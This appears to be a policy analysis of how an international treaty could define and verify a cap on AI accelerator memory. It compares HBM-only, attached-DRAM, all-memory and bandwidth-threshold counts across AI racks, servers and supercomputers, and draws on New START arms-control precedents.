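Suppose eight servers share a 10 TB pool. If each server's owner declares all the pool memory that the server can reach, the declarations add up to 80 TB. If each owner declares only the share assigned to that server on inspection day, the total could be anything from zero to 10 TB. The operator could assign the whole pool to a database the night before and return it to the AI servers after the inspectors leave. If the rule covers only memory inside a server's case, nobody has to declare the pool at all.

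Inspectors could avoid these errors by counting the modules in the box and adding them once to the total of the party that owns it. This would give the right number of gigabytes, but it might not reflect how useful that memory is. Eight servers need 5.4 TB if each keeps its own copy of DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits, but only 0.7 TB if they share one copy in a pool. A capacity cap would therefore reward sharing, at least for work that a slow link can support.

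An inspector who counts modules also can't tell what the memory is used for. A pool uses the same DDR5 as a bank's database server, and the same box can serve both AI and database work in one day. Software logs could show which servers had borrowed which parts of the pool, but the operator writes those logs and could falsify them.

The January 2026 US rule avoids these questions because a pool would affect only the chip's interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not mention CXL, but its definitions cover DRAM that a processor reaches over any link. If an H200 could reach a pool through a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection, the exporter would count that connection in both directions and add 128 GB/s to the chip's interconnect bandwidth, whether the pool held 1 TB or 100 TB.

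If the exporter did not count the connection as interconnect bandwidth, the exporter would have to count it as DRAM bandwidth. The H200's total would then rise from 4,800 GB/s to less than 5,000, still well under the limit of 6,500. The reported memory capacity would remain 141 GB. The exporter might not know about the pool, since the buyer could add it long after the chip arrived.

### Count the memory, the link or neither?

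Counting the link has practical advantages. Its maximum speed is a property of the chip, so a laboratory can test it before sale. Reassigning a memory pool doesn't cause double counting, and database servers without accelerators are left out. Under a bandwidth cap, the link also adds about the right amount for work in which the GPU itself fetches the data. A PCIe 5.0 link would add just over 1% to an H200's total bandwidth, while the GH200's link would add about 11%.

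Link speed is a poor measure of the other ways to use host memory, though. MegaTrain used a PCIe link to train a model that needed ten times as much memory as its GPU had. In Wang and colleagues' system, the CPUs read about seven times as much data per second as a PCIe 5.0 link can carry. A bandwidth cap could cover their system by also counting the CPU's memory bandwidth when the CPU runs part of a model, but inspectors would have to know what software the owner was running. Link speed does not help at all with a capacity cap, because a slow link can connect to 1 TB of memory and a fast one to only 100 GB.

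Counting the memory itself would close these gaps, but a gigabyte of DDR5 would then use as much of the allowance as a gigabyte of HBM. Yuan and colleagues list 2 to 4 TB of host memory for an H200 machine. If that machine has eight H200s, with 1.1 TB of HBM between them, counting host memory would multiply its total by about 3 to 4.5. Owners would respond by moving DRAM out of their AI servers and into pools or ordinary servers nearby. The cap would then have to cover those pools and servers too, including servers used by banks and shops.

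Counting neither server memory nor shared memory pools is defensible if the treaty mainly limits large training runs or large commercial services. For training, a separate limit on processing speed provides most of the restriction, because offloading gives a GPU room for a larger model but hardly any more operations per second. For commercial services, host memory over PCIe is a weak substitute for HBM while the model is generating text. Leaving both out is harder to defend if the treaty is meant to keep very capable models out of the hands of small groups, since one server with a gaming card can already run a model of 671 billion parameters.

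A bandwidth cap should probably count the link, even though this would miss CPUs that run experts. A capacity cap should count all host memory that an accelerator can read at hundreds of gigabytes per second, since designers could otherwise substitute it for attached memory. Leaving out slower host memory and CXL pools seems acceptable as long as processing speed has its own limit. That exemption would be harder to justify if designs such as Engram moved a large share of commercial models into ordinary DRAM.

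## Can a cap tell AI machines from supercomputers and ordinary servers?

Scientific computers need fast memory for much the same reason language models do. A simulation of the weather or of airflow around an aircraft reads a lot of data for each calculation, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. Designers of large supercomputers have therefore turned to HBM. The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. Going by the list in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), the top ten in November 2026 all use processors with HBM, so even an HBM-only count would include them.

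The table compares four machines with NVIDIA's accelerators. The node counts and memory figures for the first three come from *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). The speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic and are based on the assumptions that Fugaku's CPUs are four times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones, and that El Capitan's chip, AMD's MI300A, is as fast as one H100.

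| Machine | Processors | HBM | H200s by capacity | H100s by speed | HBM per H100 of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, Japan | 158,976 CPUs | 5.1 PB | 36,000 | 2,200 | 2,300 GB |
| El Capitan, United States | 46,080 combined CPU-GPU chips | 5.9 PB | 42,000 | 46,000 | 130 GB |
| LineShine, China | 45,360 CPUs | 1.5 PB | 10,000 | 11,000 | 130 GB |
| Lux, United States | over 4,000 GPUs | 1.1 PB | 8,000 | 10,000 | 110 GB |

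Fugaku has far more memory for its speed than any AI data centre would need. The other three have ratios close to that of the H200, which has 141 GB. LineShine, the fastest machine on the list, has no GPUs, yet this ratio doesn't distinguish it from a data centre full of AI accelerators.

Counting such machines would cause only a small error worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI hardware exceeds 15 million H100-equivalents. At 80 GB of HBM each, that would be about 1,200 PB, and Fugaku, El Capitan and LineShine together would add about 1%. Their share is probably falling, because only 27 new machines joined the TOP500 in November. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that AI buyers are taking the memory and other parts that new supercomputers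 need. But the error could be large for a country with little AI hardware. Fugaku alone would use as much of Japan's allowance as 36,000 H200s.

### HBM in CPUs and network equipment

Smaller machines use HBM too. Intel's Xeon Max is a server CPU with 64 GB of HBM in its package. It is also used alongside GPUs in Aurora, the fourth-fastest machine on the list. Microsoft rents out servers called HBv5, with custom AMD CPUs and over 400 GB of HBM, mainly for engineering simulations. Some chips for large network routers use HBM to hold data packets waiting to be sent. AMD and Intel have also sold programmable chips (FPGAs) with HBM, which a buyer can configure for tasks such as processing radar signals or filtering network traffic.

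Routers, CPUs and FPGAs probably contain little HBM compared with AI accelerators, but they make the stacks harder to track. If inspectors compared the stacks leaving the memory factories with the stacks inside accelerators, and allowed a 1% discrepancy, as the US licence exception for HBM does, stacks in routers and CPUs could account for that 1%. A party with missing stacks could also claim that they went into routers. Makers of these other products would therefore have to report their purchases as well. FPGAs are also hard to classify, since an owner can switch them between networking and AI.

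### How much AI work can a scientific machine do?

In 2024 Japanese researchers released Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 13,824 nodes of Fugaku, less than a tenth of a supercomputer that Japan had built for science. Each node is a single CPU with 32 GB of HBM. Together the nodes had 442 TB of HBM, as much as 3,100 H200s, but their 16-bit speed was only about that of 190 H100s. The researchers used about 380 billion tokens of text. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3 × 10²² operations, three times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval.

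Fugaku is an old design, and few AI developers would choose it if they could get accelerators. LineShine is a more serious case. Its LX2 processors have matrix units, circuits for the arithmetic that dominates AI, inside ordinary CPU cores. Dongarra gives the machine's peak speed as 11 million trillion 16-bit operations per second. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would reach 10²² operations in two and a half hours and 10²⁴, the amount the draft treaty bans, in eleven days.

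LineShine may not train language models well. It finished behind El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora on a benchmark that allows low-precision arithmetic, and Tom's Hardware concludes that this limits its use for AI. But the benchmark measures how fast a machine solves a large system of equations, so it is only a rough guide to training speed.

LineShine's users already train AI models on it. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes work on models that predict the forces between atoms. The work used PyTorch, the software that most AI developers use. Dongarra also reports new routines for attention, the step in which a language model uses information from earlier tokens. On average, they ran almost 14 times as fast as the best previous ones.

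The machine could also generate text. Two of its nodes together have 128 GB of HBM, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Their combined bandwidth of 16 TB/s limits output for one user to about 230 tokens a second, compared with a limit of 69 on an H200. The real speed would be much lower, because the model would be spread over four processors and, according to Tom's Hardware, HBM access depends heavily on where the software places the data.

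Cost is a better reason to expect little commercial AI on such a machine. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, or 3.8 kilowatts for the same 16-bit computing speed as one H100. An H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, not counting the rest of its server. But if a cap exempted CPUs, a party that had used up its allowance would have a reason to pay the extra cost.

Most of the other leading machines use accelerators that AI companies also buy. JUPITER in Germany and Alps in Switzerland have NVIDIA's GH200. Eagle, in seventh place, belongs to Microsoft's cloud business and runs on H100s. Lux, which the US Energy Department developed with AMD, has over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X GPUs for both science and AI. An inspector could not tell what these machines were for by looking at their hardware.

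### The memory in everything else

Counting all memory instead of only HBM would make LineShine's total nine times as large, because each node has 512 GB of DDR5 as well as 64 GB of HBM. The world's ordinary servers, phones, PCs and cars would add even more to the count.

According to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, OpenAI reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or roughly 40% of global output. That implies global output of about 2.25 million wafers a month, or 27 million a year. If an average wafer yielded 1.5 TB of memory, an illustrative figure, a year's output would be about 40 million TB. The HBM in all the world's AI machines, as estimated above, is about 3% of that.

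A billion phones a year with 8 GB each would take about a fifth of the 40 million TB, and 250 million PCs with 16 GB each would take another tenth. These figures are also illustrative, but they fit reasonably well with estimates of where memory goes. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* says data centres will take between 50% and 70% of the memory chips made in 2026, and the other CSIS article puts their share at roughly 70%. Both estimates probably include flash, so they are only approximate for DRAM.

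Even if data centres did nothing but AI, 30% to 50% of the year's memory production would go to other uses. If half of data-centre memory served AI, which is a guess, 65% to 75% of the memory in an all-memory count would be for non-AI uses. The non-AI share would be higher for memory already installed worldwide, because data centres took a smaller part of production in earlier years.

The count would include so much irrelevant memory that a 3% error in measuring the world's yearly DRAM output would be as large as all the HBM in AI machines.

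The 2026 shortage, which followed manufacturers' move to HBM, shows that AI and other buyers already compete for memory. CSIS reports that Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15% to 20%, and that DRAM accounts for up to 30% of the input costs of phones and laptops. Carmakers cannot easily switch suppliers because they take a long time to approve each part. SK Hynix's chief executive has warned of the worst shortage in the industry's history, and forecasters expect the shortage to last through at least 2027.

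An all-memory cap would make AI companies and other buyers compete for the allowance as well as for the memory itself. A government that had used up its total would have to choose between accelerators and everything else that contains DRAM, and AI companies have so far been able to outbid other buyers. A cap on AI memory alone could instead leave more memory for other buyers, since memory makers with fewer HBM orders could make more ordinary DRAM. The nine industry associations that complained to the US government about the shortage might support such a cap.

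### Why the draft treaty does not try to separate them

Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by covering both AI machines and supercomputers. Their definition of a covered chip cluster includes "every supercomputer" as an example. They explain in their notes that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and that a large enough cluster needs monitoring if its chips could be configured to train or run AI.

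Supercomputers could keep doing scientific work under this system, because monitored facilities may do non-AI work and permitted AI work. The exceptions in Article IV apply to training. The treaty's technical body could authorise activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, along with others that its director considers safe. It could also allow supervised training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A model that predicts the forces between atoms might qualify. The articles on definitions, training and the consolidation of chips contain no similar exception for scientific computers.

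This approach works for a monitoring threshold, because a scientific machine that crosses it loses some privacy but can keep running. Under a cap, if Fugaku's 5.1 PB counts, Japan has to give up the same amount of memory somewhere else. A memory cap therefore needs either a way to tell scientific machines from AI machines or a separate allowance for science.

### Sorting by use, speed or size

The simplest test would exempt any machine whose owner declares that it is used for science, but that would have exempted Fugaku while researchers were training a language model on it. A place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers would be no better as evidence of scientific use, since Microsoft's AI machine Eagle is on the list.

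Many machines also do both kinds of work. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that includes training AI models on federal data. A treaty could count half of Lux's memory, but the operator could change the split at any time. One project on LineShine combined AI with physical simulations to search ten trillion possible drug compounds in a single 22.6-hour run. Nobody could say how much of the memory was for AI, because the same nodes were available to both.

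A second test would count memory only if it is attached to a processor that is fast at low-precision arithmetic, which AI uses much more than most simulations do. Fugaku's CPUs would be exempt, because each has a TPP of about 220, compared with 15,824 for an H100. But its 158,976 CPUs together have the TPP of 2,200 H100s, well over a hundred times the 16 that the draft treaty allows without inspection.

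The test also ranks some newer chips in the wrong order. Tom's Hardware gives the LX2, a scientific CPU, a speed of 960 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 7,680. NVIDIA's H20, an AI chip, has a TPP of only about 2,400, because NVIDIA designed it to stay under US speed limits. A threshold of 5,000 would count the LX2 but not the H20, and any threshold low enough to count the H20 would also count the LX2.

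Negotiators could instead compare a chip's speed at low and high precision. Simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which AI hardly uses. Lux can perform about 63 operations at 8 bits for every one at 64 bits, while LineShine can perform only 16. A cutoff ratio of 30 would separate them, but it would exempt LineShine, which could exceed the draft treaty's threshold for banned training in under two weeks. Designers could also get AI chips exempted by adding 64-bit circuits, though these would take up area on the chip.

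A minimum cluster size excludes small machines, but it can't distinguish a large supercomputer from a large AI cluster. It also misclassifies some machines near the threshold. Forty-one Fugaku nodes have 1,312 GB of HBM, just over the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 GB, but together they have little more than half the 16-bit speed of one H100. A university with a cluster of that size would have to declare it. If host memory counted too, a bank would have to declare a single 2 TB database server, unless the treaty covered only servers with accelerators.

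### Registering every large machine

Registration with inspection can distinguish machines by their use, whatever chips they contain. Under the draft treaty, each party would submit a register of the location, type and number of chips in its covered clusters, and how they are connected, within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. A memory cap could add a separate allowance for registered scientific machines, and inspectors would check that their owners did not use them for large AI projects. The allowance would need its own ceiling, or a party could keep building machines registered as scientific and hold them in reserve for AI.

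Some governments would refuse the inspections. The United States uses El Capitan for classified simulations of nuclear weapons and would not want Chinese inspectors to see the programs running on it. If inspectors could only count the cabinets, El Capitan would stay on the scientific list even if it were used to train a language model at night.

Where inspectors do have access, they still have to recognise AI work. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a brain with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. The simulation ran at about 1% of the nodes' peak 64-bit speed because it spends much of its time fetching scattered data and passing small messages between nodes. A language model answering a single user also leaves nearly all of a chip's arithmetic units idle, so an inspector who measured only how busy the processors were could easily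 confuse it with the brain simulation.

Numerical precision is a better clue, but some simulations now use low precision to save time. Inspectors would probably have to examine the software, which many owners would resist.

The draft treaty also asks parties to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computers, so inspectors can monitor them more easily. El Capitan cannot comply, because each of its chips contains both a CPU and a GPU. LineShine's matrix units are inside its CPU cores. Scher and colleagues accept in their notes that separation is not strictly necessary and might cause more inconvenience than it saves.

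It can be hard to tell from outside how large even a well-known machine is. Tom's Hardware reports that LineShine has 20,480 nodes, while Feng and colleagues report 22,680. The 2,200 nodes in dispute would have as much HBM as about 1,000 H200s. Inspectors could settle the count by visiting the site, but only if they know the machine exists. China kept its fastest supercomputers out of the TOP500 for years before it submitted LineShine. The Next Platform cites a Hyperion Research count of five Chinese exascale machines, the class that includes El Capitan and LineShine, by the end of 2024. HBM factory records would not help inspectors find any that use DDR4.

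## How much do the totals change from one definition to another?

One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 20.7 TB of memory if a cap counts only HBM, and 74.7 TB if it counts everything. For other machines the change is larger. This section compares six machines under four definitions: the HBM-only count, the attached-DRAM count, an all-memory count that adds SRAM, host memory and shared pools, and a threshold count. The threshold count ignores memory types and includes any of a processor's own memory that it can read at more than 1 TB/s.

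The 1 TB/s cutoff is meant to separate server CPUs from graphics cards. It falls roughly halfway between AMD's previous server CPU, Turin, which reads its memory at 576 GB/s according to Tom's Hardware, and NVIDIA's slowed-down RTX 6000D card, which probably manages about 1.4 TB/s. The cutoff also counts the LPDDR on NVIDIA's Vera CPU, at 1.2 TB/s. AMD's new server CPUs, called Venice, can exceed it too, at up to 1,638 GB/s per socket. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* puts the launch of the top model in the last quarter of 2026.

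### Six machines, four counts

The first table lists what each machine contains. The H200 server is NVIDIA's DGX H200, which has 2 TB of host memory. The graphics server has eight RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition cards.

| Machine | Memory used directly by the accelerators | Host and other memory |
|---|---|---|
| H200 server | 8 × 141 GB HBM = 1.1 TB; 8 × 4.8 = 38 TB/s | 2 TB DDR5; 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 TB/s |
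| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 × 288 GB HBM = 20.7 TB; 72 × 19.2 = 1,382 TB/s | 36 × 1.5 TB LPDDR = 54 TB; 36 × 1.2 = 43 TB/s |
| Graphics server | 8 × 96 GB GDDR = 0.8 TB; 8 × 1.6 = 13 TB/s | 2 TB DDR5; 0.6 TB/s |
| Qualcomm AI200 rack | 56 × 768 GB LPDDR = 43 TB; 56 × 7.4 = 414 TB/s | Left out |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX rack | 256 × 0.5 GB SRAM = 0.13 TB; 256 × 150 = 38,400 TB/s | 32 × 384 GB DDR5 = 12.3 TB; about 10 TB/s |
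| Two-socket Venice server | None | 2 × 16 × 64 GB DDR5 = 2 TB; 2 × 1.64 = 3.3 TB/s |

Some of these entries are based on the assumptions that the graphics server has the same host memory as the H200 server and that the Venice server has one 64 GB module on each memory channel. The speed of the LPX rack's DDR5 is an estimate based on ordinary server modules. Qualcomm's specifications for the AI200 list no host memory, so that rack's all-memory total is a minimum. The totals don't include caches.

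The second table applies the four definitions.

| Machine | HBM only | Attached DRAM | All memory | Above 1 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 server | 1.1 TB, 38 TB/s | 1.1 TB, 38 TB/s | 3.1 TB, 39 TB/s | 1.1 TB, 38 TB/s |
| NVL72 rack | 20.7 TB, 1,382 TB/s | 20.7 TB, 1,382 TB/s | 74.7 TB, 1,426 TB/s | 74.7 TB, 1,426 TB/s |
| Graphics server | 0 | 0.8 TB, 13 TB/s | 2.8 TB, 13 TB/s | 0.8 TB, 13 TB/s |
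| AI200 rack | 0 | 43 TB, 414 TB/s | 43 TB, 414 TB/s | 43 TB, 414 TB/s |
| LPX rack | 0 | 0, or 8.2 TB at about 7 TB/s | 12.4 TB, 38,400 TB/s | 0.13 TB, 38,400 TB/s |
| Venice server | 0 | 0 | 2 TB, 3.3 TB/s | 2 TB, 3.3 TB/s |

A party with one of each machine would declare 22 TB under the HBM-only count and 138 TB under the all-memory count.

The ranking by capacity changes too. The AI200 rack has twice the NVL72's capacity if the cap counts attached DRAM, but little more than half if it counts all memory. This is only because Qualcomm puts the LPDDR on the accelerator cards, while NVIDIA puts it beside the CPUs. The NVL72 has more bandwidth than the AI200 under every definition.

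The oddest result is in the last column, where a Venice server with no accelerator has nearly twice the counted capacity of an H200 server but less than a tenth of the bandwidth. The LPX rack ranks last in that column by capacity but first by bandwidth, with 27 times the bandwidth of the NVL72. If the cap counts all memory, the LPX rack ranks third by capacity, almost entirely because of its DDR5.

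Totals for data centres would change in the same way, but on a larger scale. For a 100-megawatt site, NVIDIA lists 12 PB of HBM and up to 30 PB of LPDDR, which it combines as 42 PB of "fast memory". Negotiators who wanted to count both could cite that combined figure.

### What designers would build under each count

An HBM-only count would favor memory that does the same job as HBM under another name, such as the bonded memory planned for the AI200's successor, which NAND Research describes as an alternative to HBM. Qualcomm gives a rack of the successor cards an "effective" bandwidth of 7.4 PB/s, over five times that of an NVL72, though the two figures may not be comparable. Under a definition based on the name HBM or its published standard, the rack's total would be zero.

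The best argument for counting only HBM is that the count could start soon and would burden outsiders very little, since inspectors could rely on factory records and a list of chip models. Most of the burden would fall on memory makers and large AI companies, with some on the owners of supercomputers.

Counting attached DRAM would stop designers from using the easiest way around the cap, which is to solder graphics or low-power memory beside the processor. They would probably respond by moving memory to a CPU with a fast link, as in the NVL72. They could also put a smaller chip between the processor and its memory. In each of the LPX rack's 32 trays, NVIDIA lists up to 256 GB of DRAM that the Groq chips reach through "fabric expansion logic", and up to 128 GB more that they reach through the host CPU. It is debatable whether the DRAM behind the fabric expansion logic is directly connected,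 and counting it would add up to 8.2 TB per rack. Negotiators could close this gap by counting DRAM behind any chip whose main function is to pass data along.

Inspectors would have to check an attached-DRAM count by examining the boards. This count would add costs for makers of graphics cards and for buyers such as film studios and small firms with large desktops, but it would cover most substitutes for HBM and exclude phones and bank servers.

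Under an all-memory count, a party gains nothing by changing the type of memory, offloading, or borrowing from a pool. That is a strong argument for this count if the aim is to limit how large a model a party can hold at all. But owners could cut the memory they need least. Suppose a party's allowance is 31.3 TB, enough for ten H200 servers with 2 TB of host memory each. If it cuts the host memory to 256 GB per server, each server counts as 1.4 TB instead of 3.1 TB, and the party can have 22 of them. Its HBM more than doubles without raising the declared total. The servers would be worse at offloading and at storing idle conversations, but many operators would accept that.

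Inspectors would also have to check every server and pool, and everyone who buys computers would share the cost.

### How a designer could stay below 1 TB/s

The threshold count is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on what a memory is called. The best argument for it is that it would include Qualcomm's bonded memory and stacked flash as soon as they reached the market.

No bandwidth threshold correctly separates today's graphics cards from CPUs. The server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 has a bandwidth of 1,597 GB/s, the Venice CPU has 1,638 GB/s, and the workstation edition of the RTX PRO 6000 has 1,792 GB/s. Any threshold low enough to count both graphics cards also counts the CPU. A threshold of 2 TB/s would leave out all three.

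Owners could also adjust a machine to stay below the threshold. With standard DDR5 instead of the fastest modules, a Venice CPU has sixteen memory channels of 64 GB/s each, for a total of 1,024 GB/s. If the owner leaves one channel empty, the total falls to 960 GB/s and the CPU's memory no longer counts. Slowing the memory slightly in the server's settings would have the same effect. Inspectors would therefore have to check those settings as well as the hardware, or run a speed test on the machine.

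A better option for accelerator designers is to divide a card into smaller processors. An AI200 card has about 7.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Split equally among eight separate processors, that would be 0.92 TB/s each, and the rack's counted memory would fall from 43 TB to zero. To prevent this, a treaty would have to add up the bandwidth of processors that work together, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does for chips.

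The treaty would also have to specify whether reading speed is measured at the CPU or the GPU. The Vera CPU reads its own LPDDR at 1.2 TB/s, but the GPUs can read it at only about 0.9 TB/s if NVIDIA's rating for the link covers both directions. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the link as seven times as fast as PCIe 6.0, which suggests that the rating does cover both. If the treaty measured speed at the GPU, the NVL72's 54 TB of LPDDR would no longer count.

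A threshold of 200 GB/s for memory that an accelerator can read would count the 54 TB but not the Venice server. But the treaty would then have to define an accelerator, which counting by threshold was supposed to avoid. Without that definition, buyers of ordinary servers would bear a growing share of the burden as CPUs get faster.

### Giving slower memory less weight

A cap could count every type of memory but let a gigabyte of slow memory use up less of the allowance. Suppose negotiators base the weight for LPDDR on Intel's largest GPU D-Series card, which has 480 GB of memory and 1.5 TB/s of bandwidth. That is 3.2 GB/s per gigabyte, compared with 34 GB/s for the HBM in an H200, so they count a gigabyte of LPDDR as a tenth of a gigabyte of HBM.

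Qualcomm's AI200 also uses LPDDR, but it has 9.6 GB/s of bandwidth per gigabyte. Under this rule an AI200 rack would count as 4.3 TB, the same as 30 H200s, even though it has ten times their capacity and nearly three times their bandwidth. This would give parties under the cap a strong incentive to buy AI200s, and designers a strong incentive to add more data lines to LPDDR.

Negotiators could prevent this by giving each product its own weight instead of each type of memory. If the weight is proportional to bandwidth per gigabyte, however, capacity cancels out:

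weighted capacity = capacity × (bandwidth ÷ capacity) = bandwidth

The result is simply a bandwidth cap, under which an LPX rack counts as 8,000 H200s.

A compromise is to use the square root of that weight. Measured in H200s, the count for each memory is then

count = √(capacity in H200s × bandwidth in H200s)

For the memory in the last column of the second table, this formula gives 264 H200s for the NVL72, 162 for the AI200 rack, 85 for the LPX rack, 8 for the H200 server, 4 for the graphics server and 3 for the Venice server. That order seems reasonable, but doubling the memory on the same data lines raises the count by only 41%, so the formula still favours large, slow memory. The count also has no physical meaning, would be hard to explain to a parliament, and doesn't show how large a model a party can load.

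### A memory limit beside a speed limit

Separate limits avoid the need for a formula. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) between the United States and the Soviet Union limited the numbers of missiles and warheads. It also limited total throw-weight, the load that a side's missiles can carry, to 3,600 metric tons (US State Department, *START Treaty*). A side could not make up for exceeding one limit by staying below another.

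The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly sets separate thresholds for accelerator memory (1,280 GB) and speed (16 H100s). If "accelerator memory" means attached DRAM, this rule sorts the six machines well. The NVL72 exceeds both limits, the AI200 rack exceeds the memory limit, and the LPX rack exceeds the speed limit. The H200 server, with 1,128 GB and the speed of eight H100s, stays below both, as do the other two servers. If all memory counted, the H200 server and the graphics server would also need a declaration because of their host memory.

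A party could still exploit a cap on both attached DRAM and speed through its choice of hardware. If its allowances equaled 1,000 H200s in each, it could buy 293 of Intel's largest cards, which would use nearly all of its DRAM allowance but only about 190 H200s' worth of speed. The remaining speed allowance would cover five LPX racks, whose SRAM doesn't count as DRAM. If their DDR5 didn't count either, the party would have as much DRAM as 1,000 H200s and about 40 times their bandwidth. This calculation doesn't account for how well the two kinds of hardware would work together.

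The speed limit also needs a precise definition. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. These two measures are equivalent for an H100 but not for a Rubin GPU. A Rubin GPU performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, as many as about four H100s, but its 8-bit speed gives it the TPP of nearly nine. An NVL72 could therefore count as 291 or 637 H100s, depending on the measure used.

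### One warhead per bomber

A definition also has to deal with machines whose memory varies. New START, a strategic arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and that expired in February 2026, offers a precedent. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The total included the actual number of warheads on missiles, but counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it carried.

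START I had gone further by assigning an agreed number of warheads to missiles as well as bombers, without counting the warheads they actually carried, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

An agreed number per unit is easy to verify, because inspectors only have to recognise the type and count the units, but it can be badly wrong. Under New START, 60 bombers carrying 16 weapons each would count as 60 weapons rather than 960. For this reason, New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that the treaty might not require either side to remove any deployed warheads.

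For accelerators with HBM, an agreed figure per model would nearly always be correct, since owners can't add memory to a finished package. It would be less reliable for cards whose memory varies, as with bombers. For Intel's GPU D-Series, a figure of 160 GB would miss two thirds of the memory on the largest cards, while a figure of 480 GB would make owners of the small version use up three times as much allowance as its actual memory would require.

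In either case, extra memory uses none of the owner's allowance. Buyers would therefore choose the largest version, and any agreed figure below the maximum would soon be too low. Setting the figure at the maximum is safer but would penalize owners of ordinary graphics cards. An RTX 4090 would have to count as 48 GB because some workshops double its memory, although nearly all of these cards have 24 GB.

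A cap could treat the versions differently if inspectors could tell them apart. New START required bombers equipped for nuclear weapons to be distinguishable from bombers of the same type not equipped for them. A card maker could likewise sell a small version on a recognisable board with no room for more memory chips, and the smaller figure would apply only to that version. This would not help with cards already sold.

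An agreed figure would also work for the NVL72, whose CPUs use LPDDR in removable modules. NVIDIA lists "up to" 54 TB per rack, and an operator could remove half of it before an inspection and put it back the next day. If every rack counted as having 54 TB of LPDDR, removing modules would not lower the total.

Inspectors could still record the actual amount of memory. Under New START, they had the right to check how many nuclear weapons were on a bomber, even though the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The parties could similarly check a sample of cards to find out when an agreed figure no longer matched the actual amount.

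### Changing the definition later

Published memory figures can change within a year, even for the same product. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported 1.6 PB/s of HBM bandwidth for the NVL72, and NVIDIA now lists 1.4 PB/s. Because memory technology changes faster than treaties do, a cap needs one procedure for updating figures and another for deciding whether a new kind of memory counts.

Under New START, the two sides could agree on changes to the treaty's technical protocol in a joint commission, without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Each side also had to exhibit new types of weapon so that the other could confirm their characteristics. A memory treaty could use both ideas. The maker of a new accelerator would present one for inspectors to open and measure, and the commission would add the accelerator's figures to a list.

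Adding a new kind of memory is more contentious, because it uses up somebody's allowance. The New START treaty gave each side only the right to raise the question when it believed a new kind of weapon was emerging. If the other side disagreed, nothing in that provision brought the weapon under the limits.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give more power to a technical body and its director-general. The body could propose changes to technical definitions, but the United States and China, the first members of the executive council, could each veto them. In an emergency, the director-general could change a definition alone and immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

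These emergency powers cover the limits on training, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. They do not expressly cover the definition of accelerator memory, and changing the cluster size is a poor substitute. If a new rack used a type of memory that the definition left out, the director-general could halve the memory limit from 1,280 GB to 640 GB. That would bring in the H200 server and the graphics server, but the new rack would still count as having 0 GB.

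Adding definitions to the emergency list would fix that, but the veto is probably a bigger problem than delay. Companies usually announce accelerators a year or more before they ship them, so the technical body would have time to decide. But a government whose own industry made the uncounted memory could block the change, or wait thirty days for it to lapse. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that any new memory above an agreed speed counts until the council exempts it. Either government could then keep the memory in the count by refusing to exempt it.

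A wider definition would also need a transition period, because a party could exceed its cap as soon as the definition changed, without buying anything. NVIDIA is helping the Japanese company Noetra build a system with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs. The system would have 7.9 PB of HBM, or up to 28.5 PB of memory if the CPUs' memory is included. If the parties extended an HBM-only cap to CPU memory, they would have to raise Japan's cap or give the country time to remove hardware. New START allowed seven years for reductions, which is longer than most accelerators stay in use.
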